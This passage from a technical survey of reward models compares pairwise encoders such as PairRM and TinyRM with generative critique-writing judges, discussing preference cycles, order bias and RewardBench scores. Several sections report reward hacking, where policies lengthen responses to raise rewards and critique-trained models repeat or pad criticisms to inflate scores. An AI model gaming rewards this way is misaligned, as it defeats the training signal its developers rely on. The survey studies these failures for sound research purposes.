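The methods can disagree sharply when the verdicts form a cycle. Suppose that A beats B by 2, B beats C by 1, and C beats A by 0.5:

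| Response | Wins | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

MaxWins gives a three-way tie, and MaxLogits ranks A first, then C, then B. The single pass always selects the last response, so the random order decides the result. If the order is A, B, C, then A beats B but loses to C. If it is B, C, A, then B beats C but loses to A.

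No set of pointwise scores can reproduce these verdicts. They would require

$$r(A) > r(B), \qquad r(B) > r(C), \qquad r(C) > r(A)$$

but the first two inequalities imply that r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third. The best a pointwise model can do is to get two of the three comparisons right. If its training data contains all three equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the three scores are equal, which amounts to predicting 50% for every pair.

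### How much cycles matter

Preferences can form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes. A might beat B on accuracy, B beat C on clarity, and C beat A on tone. Majority preferences can also form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. If three annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Liu, Long and colleagues prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. They also prove that, under a standard model of random rankings with at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

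That theorem is a weaker objection to pointwise scoring than it sounds, because a single cycle among many responses is enough to satisfy it. If three annotators each rank three responses at random, a cycle appears in only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%. Real preferences are not random, and annotators who mostly agree will produce fewer cycles.

Cycles also can't explain why the original PairRanker did well. Its training labels came from BARTScore, which gives each response a single number, so they never contained a cycle. Any cycle in PairRanker's predictions therefore contradicted those labels. If pairwise input helped, it must have helped the network detect differences between the responses.

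A model can represent cycles without encoding two responses together. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes giving each response a vector instead of a single number. A formula then turns two vectors into a preference score, which changes sign when the responses swap places, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains. In experiments on data built to contain cycles, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma decoder using this approach could capture them.

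### The MixInstruct experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested PairRanker on MixInstruct, a dataset they built from 110,000 prompts, with 5,000 held out for testing. Eleven open models, including Vicuna, Open Assistant and Alpaca, answered every prompt. ChatGPT then compared all 55 pairs of answers to each test prompt, and the researchers used these comparisons to rank the answers from 1 to 11.

The three baseline rankers were all pointwise. MLM-Scoring hides the tokens of a response one at a time and adds up the log-probabilities that a masked language model gives them. SimCLS encodes the prompt and the response separately and measures how similar their vectors are. SummaReranker encodes the prompt together with one response. The table shows the average rank of the response each method selected (lower is better), how often that response was in the top three, and the correlation between the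 method's full ranking and ChatGPT's.

| Selection method | Average rank | In top three | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.14 | 29.1% | 0.00 |
| MLM-Scoring | 7.00 | 21.5% | 0.00 |
| Always Open Assistant | 3.90 | 52.0% | – |
| Highest BARTScore | 3.69 | 57.3% | 0.38 |
| SummaReranker | 3.66 | 57.5% | 0.41 |
| SimCLS | 3.50 | 60.7% | 0.40 |
| PairRanker | 3.20 | 65.1% | 0.47 |

PairRanker outperformed BARTScore, even though its training labels came from BARTScore, which also has access to the reference answer. This may be because training on many examples averaged out some of the metric's noise. MLM-Scoring did worse than random choice, so an encoder's pretraining alone was no use for ranking these answers.

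SummaReranker is the closest pointwise counterpart, but it also has a different output layer and learns to separate the single best response from the rest, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise input. Tests on other tasks provide somewhat better evidence. In summarization, the two rankers improved ROUGE-1 by similar amounts, 5.8% for SummaReranker and 6.4% for PairRanker. In Chinese-English translation, where the candidates are much shorter and more alike, SummaReranker improved the standard quality metric by 0.6% and PairRanker by 6.1%. We would expect this pattern if direct comparison helps most when differences are small.

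All the MixInstruct ranks depend on ChatGPT's judgment, and Jiang and colleagues did no human evaluation.

### A pointwise model on the same encoder

OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* also starts from DeBERTa-v3-large, but it takes a question and one answer and outputs a single score. It uses the standard DeBERTa classification code, which computes the score from the first token's vector. This wouldn't work with a causal mask, because the first token couldn't attend to the question or answer.

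OpenAssistant trained the model on four datasets, all of which are also in PairRM's training data. On held-out pairs, it picked the preferred answer 61.6% of the time for web-based question answering, 71.5% for summaries and 69.3% for Anthropic's dialogues. It also scored 99.9% on a synthetic dataset, but this means little because OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern reveals the better answer. An earlier OpenAssistant model on the same encoder reached only 55.6% on the Anthropic dialogues, so training details can change accuracy by more than 13 points even when the architecture and input format stay the same.

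The PairRM model card reports results on different tests. On MT-Bench, PairRM agreed with human preferences 59% of the time, compared with 56% for UltraRM (a pointwise decoder with 13 billion parameters) and 64% for GPT-4. On Anthropic's test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, PairRM scored 84.6, UltraRM 83.7 and GPT-4 88.7. The card attributes PairRM's performance to two-way attention and good training data, but it doesn't include a comparison with a causal model of the same size trained the same way. PairRM's training data also resembled both tests.

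PairRM did much worse on RewardBench. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 58.0, with 90.2 on ordinary chat but 48.8 on reasoning and 39.8 on safety, the last two below chance. He, Wang and colleagues then trained PairRM further on its own confident predictions for up to 990,000 unlabeled pairs. The average rose to 70.1 and safety to 88.9, though the score on difficult chat questions fell from 53.3 to 43.0. Much of the original weakness was evidently not due to the encoder's limits.

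### Order bias

PairRM can rank the same two responses differently when their order is swapped, because the encoder represents each token's position. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training and found that the ranking then stayed the same after a swap more than 90% of the time. It changed more often when the responses were close in quality.

The usual remedy is to run both orders and combine the results:

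$$m_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{AB} - s_{BA})$$

Suppose the true margin of A over B is 0.4, and the model adds 0.8 to whichever response comes first. With A first, the difference is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 in favor of A. With B first, it is −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4 in favor of B. These results conflict, but the formula gives (1.2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.4, the true margin. The formula cancels a constant position bonus exactly, but position effects that depend on the content can leave an error.

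Running both orders does not correct a bias toward features of the response itself, such as its length. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues found that language models acting as judges favor wordy and authoritative answers more strongly in pairwise comparisons than when they rate answers one at a time. They studied language-model judges, and a trained encoder may behave differently, but the finding is a reason to doubt that side-by-side comparison is always more careful.

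### Supplying a reward for reinforcement learning

Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO need a number for each response, while PairRM gives a number only for a pair. (Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on labeled pairs, can use its verdicts directly.) One solution is to compare every response to a prompt with the same reference response and use the margin as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = s(y, y_{\text{ref}})$$

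*llm-blender 0.0.2* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2024) provides a function that does this. By default, the reference is the longest response in the group, but the developer can supply another. Each response then has a single score, so the ranking has no cycles, but it can depend on the reference. In the earlier example, with A as the reference, C scores 0.5, A scores 0 and B scores −2, so C comes first. With B as the reference, A scores 2, B scores 0 and C scores −1, so A comes first.

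Later work has kept the comparisons and changed how they become rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, observed that as a policy improves, a language-model judge gives nearly all the policy's responses similar scores, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the judge's noise. They compare each response with a reference that the policy writes by always choosing the most probable token, use the results to seed a knockout tournament, and reward responses by their final rank. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reports average quality scores of 39.0 for policies trained with pointwise rewards, 46.3 with comparisons of all pairs and 52.3 with repeated tournaments. Both projects used language-model judges, so the gains may be smaller over a reward model with a scalar head, whose scores are not confined to a fixed scale.

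### Pairwise scoring with a decoder

Decoders can score pairs too. In work by He and colleagues, a decoder reads the prompt, response A and response B as one text and is trained to produce the letter of the better response. The probability of "A" serves as the preference score. Like Jiang and colleagues, they randomized the order of the responses during training.

Trained on the full set of labeled pairs, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma decoder scored 65.8 on RewardBench, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 86.2. The self-trained PairRM scored 70.1 with a fifth of Gemma's parameters. The encoder and the decoders had different training data, so the direction of attention is only one possible reason PairRM outscored Gemma.

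## TinyRM: an encoder that fills in a blank to choose a response

TinyRM is a family of pairwise reward models built on the encoder ModernBERT. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained versions with 150 million and 400 million parameters and reported that the larger ones rival a decoder 175 times their size on reasoning and safety. Pan presented the work as a workshop poster at ICML, a machine learning conference, and calls the results preliminary. Like PairRM, TinyRM takes two responses in one input, but it has no separate scoring network. It chooses between them using the layer that ModernBERT used in pretraining to fill in missing words.

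### A verdict in one token

The input consists of an instruction and problem statement, two responses labeled choice 0 and choice 1, and an unfinished sentence about which is better. For the earlier triangle question it would look roughly like this, with a blank in place of the mask symbol:

```
Which response is more correct?
What kind of triangle has angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees?
Choice 0: Acute and scalene.
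Choice 1: Obtuse.
The better option is choice ___
```

At the blank, the output layer computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct digit. If we compare only the two digits, the probability that choice 0 is better is

$$\frac{P(0)}{P(0)+P(1)} = \sigma(z_0 - z_1)$$

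where $z_0$ and $z_1$ are their logits. Logits of 4.0 and 2.5 give a preference of 82% for choice 0. The formula looks like the Bradley-Terry model, but both logits depend on the whole input, as PairRM's scores do.

The blank comes last, so unlike PairRM's readout, this one would work equally well with a causal mask. A decoder could predict "0" or "1" as the next token, much as the decoders of He and colleagues predicted a letter. Any benefit of two-way attention in TinyRM must therefore come from the vectors of earlier tokens, such as those of choice 0, which can draw on choice 1.

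The correct digit has to vary during training, because a model could otherwise get every pair right by always predicting the same digit. Pan reports no test that swaps the two responses, so it is unclear how often TinyRM's choice depends on their order.

Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, had already taught the larger ModernBERT to answer questions this way. They trained it on 20 million examples with one-token answers from FLAN, a collection of instruction datasets, mostly by having it predict the masked answer. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, it scored 43.1%, compared with 35.8% for SmolLM2-360M, a decoder of similar size, and 45.8% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The same training worked much less well with other encoders. RoBERTa-Large, from 2019, scored 33.1%, and GTE-en-MLM-Large, which has a modern architecture but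 less varied pretraining data, scored 36.7%. Clavié and colleagues mainly credit ModernBERT's pretraining data for the difference. Pan used the original ModernBERT, not their tuned version, but the experiment suggests that an older encoder might not have worked as well for TinyRM.

### Two readouts that did worse

Pan first tried two other readouts. One passed either the first token's vector or the average of all the token vectors to a new classification layer. The other labeled every token as chosen or rejected, depending on which response it came from. This was meant to get a richer training signal from each pair, but chosen and rejected responses often share many words, so many of these labels are not very informative. Pan reports that filling in the blank did significantly better than both alternatives but gives no scores for them.

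Clavié and colleagues found almost no such advantage. After full training on seven text classification tasks, their masked-token model averaged 84.7 and a ModernBERT with a classification layer averaged 84.4. Pan may have seen a larger difference because the training runs were short. One pass over TinyRM's reasoning data takes only about 213 updates, and a new classification layer starts from random weights, while the masked-token layer has already learned to predict words. Pan also doesn't say whether the classification version received one response or two, so the input format may have changed along with the readout.

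### Frozen layers and DoRA

Pan limited how much of the network could change during training. All the models in the main results kept some of their lower layers frozen, to preserve general knowledge of language while the upper layers learned the task. The reasoning models also used weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation (DoRA), which builds on an earlier method called LoRA. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $BA$, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. DoRA also separates the length of each column of weights from its direction:

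$$W' = m\,\frac{W + BA}{\lVert W + BA\rVert}$$

The division gives every column a length of 1, and training adjusts the lengths $m$ separately. Pan set the inner dimension of $BA$, its rank, to 128. For a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix, $B$ and $A$ together have 262,144 entries, a quarter of the original 1,048,576.

Pan found that DoRA gave significantly better results on reasoning than ordinary training, but again gave no figures. Pan argues that DoRA brings out abilities the encoder already has. The improvement might also come from less overfitting on a fairly small dataset.

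For each model, Pan searched for the best learning rate, DoRA rank, number of frozen layers and wording of the instruction. The table shows the training data size and number of frozen layers used for the reported results. The larger ModernBERT has 28 layers and the smaller one has 22.

| Model | Training pairs | Frozen layers, 400M | Frozen layers, 150M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 182,500 | 26 | 2 |
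| Reasoning | 54,600 | 12 | 17 |
| Safety | 42,100 | 7 | 12 |
| All domains | 279,200 | 5 | – |

The number of frozen layers follows no clear pattern. The best large chat model had only its top two layers trained, while the best small one had all but its bottom two trained. Some of this difference is probably due to chance in the search, so these numbers aren't a reliable guide for other developers.

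The reasoning pairs all come from a version of an earlier Skywork release with its RewardBench overlap removed. The safety data combines 15,200 Skywork pairs with 26,900 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. For chat, Pan used 7,220 Skywork pairs, 14,300 comparisons of web-based answers and 161,000 pairs of Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The Anthropic pairs make up 88% of the chat data.

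### Results on RewardBench

Pan trained a separate specialist model for each domain, plus one large model on all the data. The "overall" column is the plain average of the other three. Llama3-SteerLM-RM is a decoder reward model from Nvidia, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a chat model used as a judge.

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, large specialists | 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
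| TinyRM, small specialists | 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM, one model for all domains | 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |

TinyRM's reasoning score is much higher than those of earlier encoder reward models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reported reasoning scores of 49.0 for PairRM, 49.8 for a variant called Better-PairRM, and 34.0 for OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), the pointwise model from the previous section. None of the three did better than guessing. TinyRM differs from those models in several ways, including its base encoder, its pretraining data and the number of preference pairs about mathematics and code.

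On *RewardBench*, the OpenAssistant model scores 83.2 on ordinary chat, 22.8 on difficult chat, 75.1 on safety, 34.0 on reasoning and 54.3 overall. Many of the rejected responses in the difficult chat section look good but answer a slightly different question. Reversing all the model's choices in that section would raise its score there to about 77, level with ArmoRM, the best open reward model in the paper. The OpenAssistant model had evidently learned to reward some surface quality that the better responses in this section tend to lack.

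Those figures also cast doubt on Pan's chat column. Pan merged the two chat sections with a weighted average, but weighting the OpenAssistant scores by the number of prompts (358 ordinary and 456 difficult) gives about 49, not Pan's 82.8. Pan may have used a later test run, since the model's reasoning and safety scores also differ slightly. But with those weights, even a model with a perfect score on ordinary chat would need 69 on difficult chat to average 82.8. Pan's weights probably favored the easier section. If so, TinyRM's 78.8 is probably too high as well.

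The safety score is more convincing. In 490 of RewardBench's 740 safety items, the better response is a refusal, and in the other 250 it is a helpful answer to a harmless request that sounds dangerous. A model that always preferred the refusal would score 66%. The large specialist scored 89.3%, so it must have chosen correctly for at least 68% of the harmless requests, even though it was asked only which response was safer.

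### How well the comparison with a 70B decoder holds up

TinyRM scores 0.6 points higher than the 70B model in reasoning. The sampling error of a score in this domain is about 0.8 points, so the two are statistically tied.

Better decoders than the 70B model were also available. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scores 97.3 on reasoning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B at 96.7. That model was trained on the Skywork collection, which also supplied TinyRM's reasoning pairs. It is 20 times TinyRM's size and makes fewer than half as many errors, 3.3% against 8.8%. The 175-fold size difference between TinyRM and the 70B model therefore exaggerates how large a size disadvantage TinyRM overcomes.

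The difference in input format is a bigger problem. RewardBench normally scores each response separately and counts a win if the better one scores higher, whereas TinyRM takes both responses together as input. Pan acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like but argues that developers can design real applications to fit TinyRM's format. This is reasonable for best-of-n, where *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also uses a pairwise model, but less so for reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each response.

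Having both responses in the input may help most in reasoning. Many of the code items pair a correct program with one that differs by only one or two tokens, and an encoder given both can find the difference directly. The scores of two Llama 3 decoders of similar size in *RewardBench* fit this explanation. The pairwise one scores 94.7 on reasoning and the pointwise one 86.4, while their scores in the other three sections differ by less than 2 points. However, the two may also differ in their training data, and Wang and colleagues found that pairwise input lowered their decoder's accuracy. Still, even a tenth of the 8.3-point gap in reasoning would account for TinyRM's lead over the 70B model.

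Another weakness is that the mathematics items pair a reference solution written by a person with a wrong solution written by a language model, so a reward model could score well by recognizing human writing. Lambert and colleagues themselves warn that formats in the reasoning section may contain such cues. Pairwise input might also make differences in style easier to detect.

The search for settings may also have raised TinyRM's scores. Pan doesn't mention a separate validation set. If the search selected models by their RewardBench scores, the reported results partly reflect luck, because they come from the best of many runs.

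Pan leaves to future work the tests that would show how much the prompt, DoRA and frozen layers each contribute. Pan also doesn't compare TinyRM with a decoder of similar size trained on the same pairs, although such a decoder could use almost the same input and predict the digit as its next token. Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter decoder scores 85.2 on RewardBench while scoring responses one at a time, but its developers used far more data. Skywork's average also gives chat half the total weight. Counting Pan's chat column twice to match lowers TinyRM's average from 86.4 to 84.5, so the two models are about equal. TinyRM is good evidence that a small encoder can be a capable reward model, but it doesn't show that two-way attention is the reason.

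### Specialists and a general model

The score of 86.4 comes from three specialist models with 1.2 billion parameters in total. Each runs only on its own domain, so scoring a pair still takes no more compute than one pass through a 400-million-parameter model, which Pan estimates is about a hundredth of the usual compute per token. But choosing the right specialist requires knowing each pair's domain. RewardBench labels every item with its domain, whereas real requests arrive without labels and can belong to several domains. If a user asks for a script that deletes files on another person's computer, the reasoning specialist might score the working script higher and the safety specialist might score the refusal higher. Pan doesn't report how well the specialists perform outside their domains, so we don't know how much a wrong choice would reduce accuracy.

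The single model for all domains avoids this problem but loses 7.8 points on chat, 14.5 on reasoning and 10.1 on safety. Its average is lower than even the small specialists' average. Pan also gave it a different instruction for each domain, so a developer would still have to identify the domain to reproduce the 75.6.

This gap doesn't prove that a 400-million-parameter encoder is too small to cover all three domains. The general model was trained without DoRA, which Pan found especially helpful for reasoning, and only a fifth of its training pairs were about reasoning, so better settings or a more balanced mixture might recover some of the loss. Pan also tried averaging the specialists' weights into one model but couldn't get good results in every domain.

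A developer who only needs to rank answers to programming questions can use the reasoning specialist. For a general chat system, 75.6 is the fairer figure to compare with a decoder's score, because decoder reward models on RewardBench usually use the same weights for every domain.

### Why chat was the weakest domain

Pan offers two explanations for the chat results. ModernBERT had none of the conversational tuning that many open decoders receive, and there is little high-quality public preference data for chat.

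The first explanation has some direct support. When Pan trained the encoder for one pass over OpenAssistant's second collection of conversations, the chat score rose from 78.8 to 83.9. If the resulting model replaced the original chat specialist, TinyRM's overall average would be 88.1. But Pan didn't run a control with an equal amount of other text, so some of the gain could come from extra training of any kind.

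The second explanation is only partly convincing, because larger public collections of chat preferences, such as UltraFeedback, already existed. The quality of the data Pan used is a more likely problem. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on test sets from older preference collections, including Anthropic's dialogues, is limited to 60% to 70% because annotators disagree so often. Most of the chat specialist's training data has labels of this kind.

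Another encoder's results show how much the choice of data can matter. The model card *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model* describes a DeBERTa with 184 million parameters trained on UltraFeedback. It picked the preferred response in 70.3% of 1,987 UltraFeedback test pairs, compared with 60.1% for OpenAssistant's larger model. According to the card, this doesn't mean the smaller model is better overall, because its training and test data came from the same source. The smaller model got only 40% right on 15 pairs judged by people, though that is too few pairs to prove much.

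### Other recent encoder reward models

Pooled readouts remain in use despite Pan's disappointing results with them. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) introduces PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter reward model based on ModernBERT. It takes a generated answer and a reference answer as input and turns a pooled vector into a score between 0 and 1. It was trained on answers rated from 1 to 5 against a reference. GRPO can use the score directly, without comparisons between responses, but only for prompts that have a reference answer. Judging an answer against a reference is also easier than TinyRM's task.

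*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) combines an encoder's pooled vector $h$ with a list $f$ of separately defined features of the prompt and response:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h + \phi^\top f + \psi^\top (h \odot f)$$

The first term is an ordinary linear head, the second adds a fixed weight for each feature, and the third lets a feature's effect depend on the text. The score is easier to inspect because a developer can see how much the features contribute, although the third term makes those contributions harder to interpret.

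Pan tested TinyRM only on the original RewardBench, and small models can do much worse on newer benchmarks, as Skywork's smallest decoder does on RewardBench 2. Pan also did not train a policy with TinyRM. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. A reward model with 400 million parameters could be at least as easy to exploit as the 7-billion-parameter one, even if it is accurate on a benchmark.

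Larger encoders might reduce these problems. Going from 150 million to 400 million parameters raised TinyRM's specialist scores by 5.3 points on chat, 7.9 on reasoning and 10.9 on safety. But size has not always helped. OpenAssistant also trained a reward model on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge. It did better on summaries than the DeBERTa in the table (73.3% against 71.5%), but worse on web-based answers and Anthropic's dialogues. In early 2025, Clavié and colleagues knew of no masked language model with over a billion parameters and a recent training mixture. *NeoMME* (2026) lists EuroBERT among the encoders released since ModernBERT, and the largest EuroBERT has 2.1 billion parameters, about five times as many as the larger TinyRM.

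## ESFP-RM and generative reward models: scoring after a written explanation

A generative reward model is a decoder that usually writes a critique before giving a verdict, whereas PairRM and TinyRM give a verdict directly. It receives the prompt, one or two responses, and instructions for judging them. It then generates the critique and ends with a verdict, such as "A" or "B" for a pair of responses or "yes" or "no" for a single response. The reward can be the verdict itself or the probability of the verdict token, which gives a finer scale.

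For the triangle question, the critique might check that all three angles are below 90 degrees and that no two are equal. When the model then predicts the verdict, this working is part of its input. If $x$ is the prompt with its responses and $c$ is a critique, the overall probability of verdict A is

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, P(A \mid x, c)$$

A model can't go through every possible critique, so it normally writes one critique $c$ and uses $P(A \mid x, c)$. A second run can produce a different critique and a different verdict.

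Writing a critique also partly compensates for a decoder's causal mask, because every token of the critique comes after both responses and can attend to all of them. An encoder has no causal mask but can't write a critique, so ESFP-RM (2025) uses a decoder to write the explanations and an encoder to judge the responses.

### Critiques only for uncertain cases

Writing a critique takes time. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single decoder that can judge a pair of responses with or without a critique. They started from the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and used only 20,000 preference pairs.

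In the first stage, the model learned to give its verdict, A or B, as the first token. One part of the loss widens the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong letters, and the other, −log(P(A) + P(B)), penalizes probability that goes to any other token. In the second stage, the team added "tie" to the end of the prompt as a signal to reason at length. They trained this mode with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted answer.

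In use, the model always makes the quick judgment first. Two measures of confidence then determine whether it goes on to write a critique:

$$C^I = |P(A) - P(B)|, \qquad C^T = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in \text{top } k} \log P(t)$$

The sum runs over the 20 most probable tokens other than A and B, so $C^T$ is high when those tokens have almost no probability. The model writes a critique only if both measures fall below their thresholds. Each threshold is the measure's average over the training pairs that the quick mode got right. For the 8B model, the thresholds are 0.642 for $C^I$ and 15.1 for $C^T$. If P(A) is 0.70 and P(B) is 0.25, $C^I$ is 0.45, and the model writes a critique if $C^T$ is also below its threshold. If P(A) is 0.95 and P(B) is 0.04, $C^I$ is 0.91, and the model chooses A without writing a critique.

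The table shows the accuracy of the 8B model in each mode. JudgeBench tests factual and logical correctness on hard problems. The last row shows the Skywork-V2 model that is also built on Qwen3 8B. This model has a scalar head and generates no text.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgment only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Critique for every pair | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
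| Critique when uncertain | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

Critiques add 6.6 points on average. The mixed mode keeps the full gain with 22.5% fewer tokens than writing a critique every time, but the reduction is smallest on the hardest problems (6% on JudgeBench, against 39% on RewardBench). The mixed mode also cuts the average time per pair from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds, while a quick judgment alone takes about 0.12 seconds.

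Wu and colleagues describe the mixed mode's accuracy as state of the art, but their table omits the strongest Skywork-V2 model, the 8B Llama version. Even the Qwen3 version beats the mixed mode on two of the three benchmarks, and at 4 billion parameters the two approaches tie at 81.4. The generative model's clearer advantage is that it needed less than a thousandth as many preference pairs as Skywork, although its input also includes both responses, while the scalar model's doesn't.

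A critique can also turn a correct judgment into a wrong one. On JudgeBench, critiques corrected the quick judgment for 25.7% of the pairs and made it wrong for 18.1%. The confidence measures predict only roughly which will happen. They send 95.8% of the correctable errors to the slow mode, but they send 61% of all pairs there.

The quick stage was useful training for the slow one. Without it, the 4B model often failed to reach a definite verdict on JudgeBench and scored 55.1, compared with 69.4 when the quick stage was included.

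### Right verdicts with wrong critiques

The training reward in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* depends on the verdict and the format, so a model can earn it with a poor critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens. They compared critiques from generative models with critiques that human annotators had written for the same HelpSteer3 pairs. When a model's verdict was correct, its critique failed to match the human one in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, an open generative reward model. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the model called both answers factually correct and preferred A for its structure. The annotator also preferred A, but because B contained historical errors.

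With only two possible verdicts, luck goes a long way. Suppose a model finds the real reason with probability $q$ and otherwise guesses. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = q + \frac{1-q}{2}, \qquad \text{lucky share of correct verdicts} = \frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

An accuracy of 80% implies $q = 0.6$, so a quarter of the correct verdicts are lucky guesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on HelpSteer3 is 80%, so guessing could account for most of its 34%. Mathematics problems with open answers are much harder to guess, and the team found almost no correct answers with invalid reasoning on them.

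The percentages may be somewhat too high, since a sound critique can make a valid point that the annotator left out. Another language model also judged whether the critiques matched. The team checked this method on only 49 critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the team's labels 92% of the time, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini, which the team used in training, agreed 86% of the time.

Their remedy, RM-NLHF, pays a bonus for a good critique:

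$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{wrong verdict} \\ 1 & \text{right verdict, critique doesn't match} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{right verdict, critique matches} \end{cases}$$

A badly formatted answer gets −1. The critique counts as a match if its F1 score against the main points of the human critique exceeds 0.5. If the annotator makes three main points and the model makes four, two of which match, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57, so the model gets the bonus. Few datasets contain human critiques, so the team trained a second model to predict the reward for pairs without them. They kept updating this second model as the critiques changed during training, because its accuracy otherwise declined.

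In an ablation with a 7-billion-parameter model, the critique reward raised the average score over seven test sets from 61.6 to 63.4. (Wang and colleagues give the higher figure as 64.8, but the seven scores in their table average 63.4.) The difference was much larger when the reward models were used to choose answers or train policies. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the policy solved 77.1% of the problems with a single answer. Choosing the best of eight answers with a reward model trained on verdicts alone lowered this to 75.0%, while choosing with RM-NLHF raised it to 86.0%. The team also trained one policy with each reward model. The policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four language-model judges. This fits the earlier collapse of the policy trained with RRM-32B, a reward model that often gave unsound reasons.

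Models can also learn to hack critique scores. When Wang and colleagues scored critiques by recall alone, the model learned to list as many criticisms as possible. Scoring by F1 delayed the hacking, but the model eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, so they told the language model that compares the critiques to check for repetition first.

Several other projects from 2026 also reward more than the verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies a score for the reasons by the score for the verdict, so a correct verdict with no matching reason gets a reward of 0, whereas RM-NLHF would still give it 1. *EnGRICH* (2026) combines a small set of human critiques with a larger set of plain preference labels, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) has the model write its own criteria and rewards those criteria as well.

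*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that rewarding only the verdict can teach a model to check a solution properly, provided that the right verdict depends on following the individual steps. A lucky guess still earns the reward, but careful checking earns it more often. The argument is more plausible for checking step-by-step solutions than for comparing two chat responses, where a model can often pick the better one from its style.

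Generative reward models also seem to need to be large to match scalar ones. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF averaged 63.4, below the 68.7 of an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with a scalar head. The 32-billion-parameter RM-NLHF averaged 73.0, slightly above the 71.8 of INF-ORM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters. ESFP-RM's generative competitors have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

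### How ESFP-RM scores a response

In *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that masked language models can judge responses better than decoders if they are given explanations. Their system, ESFP-RM ("explanation based slot framework for prediction"), pairs a decoder from Meta's 2022 OPT family with BERT-large or DeBERTa-large and scores one response at a time.

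OPT first writes two explanations of the same response, one for each possible label, so it does not have to decide which label is right. One prompt labels the answer correct and calls for an explanation of why it is helpful, honest and harmless. The other labels it incorrect and calls for an explanation of why it is unhelpful, deceptive and harmful. Each explanation should be 50 to 80 words long and must not restate the label.

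The encoder then processes the response twice, once with each explanation. For the triangle question, the first input would look roughly like this:

```
What kind of triangle has angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees?
Acute and scalene.
and the answer is correct? ___ (Yes/No)?
because: The answer is helpful, as it names both properties ...
```

In the second input, the last line might argue that the answer is unhelpful because it gives no reasons. For each input, the encoder computes the probability of "Yes" at the blank, and the higher of the two becomes the reward:

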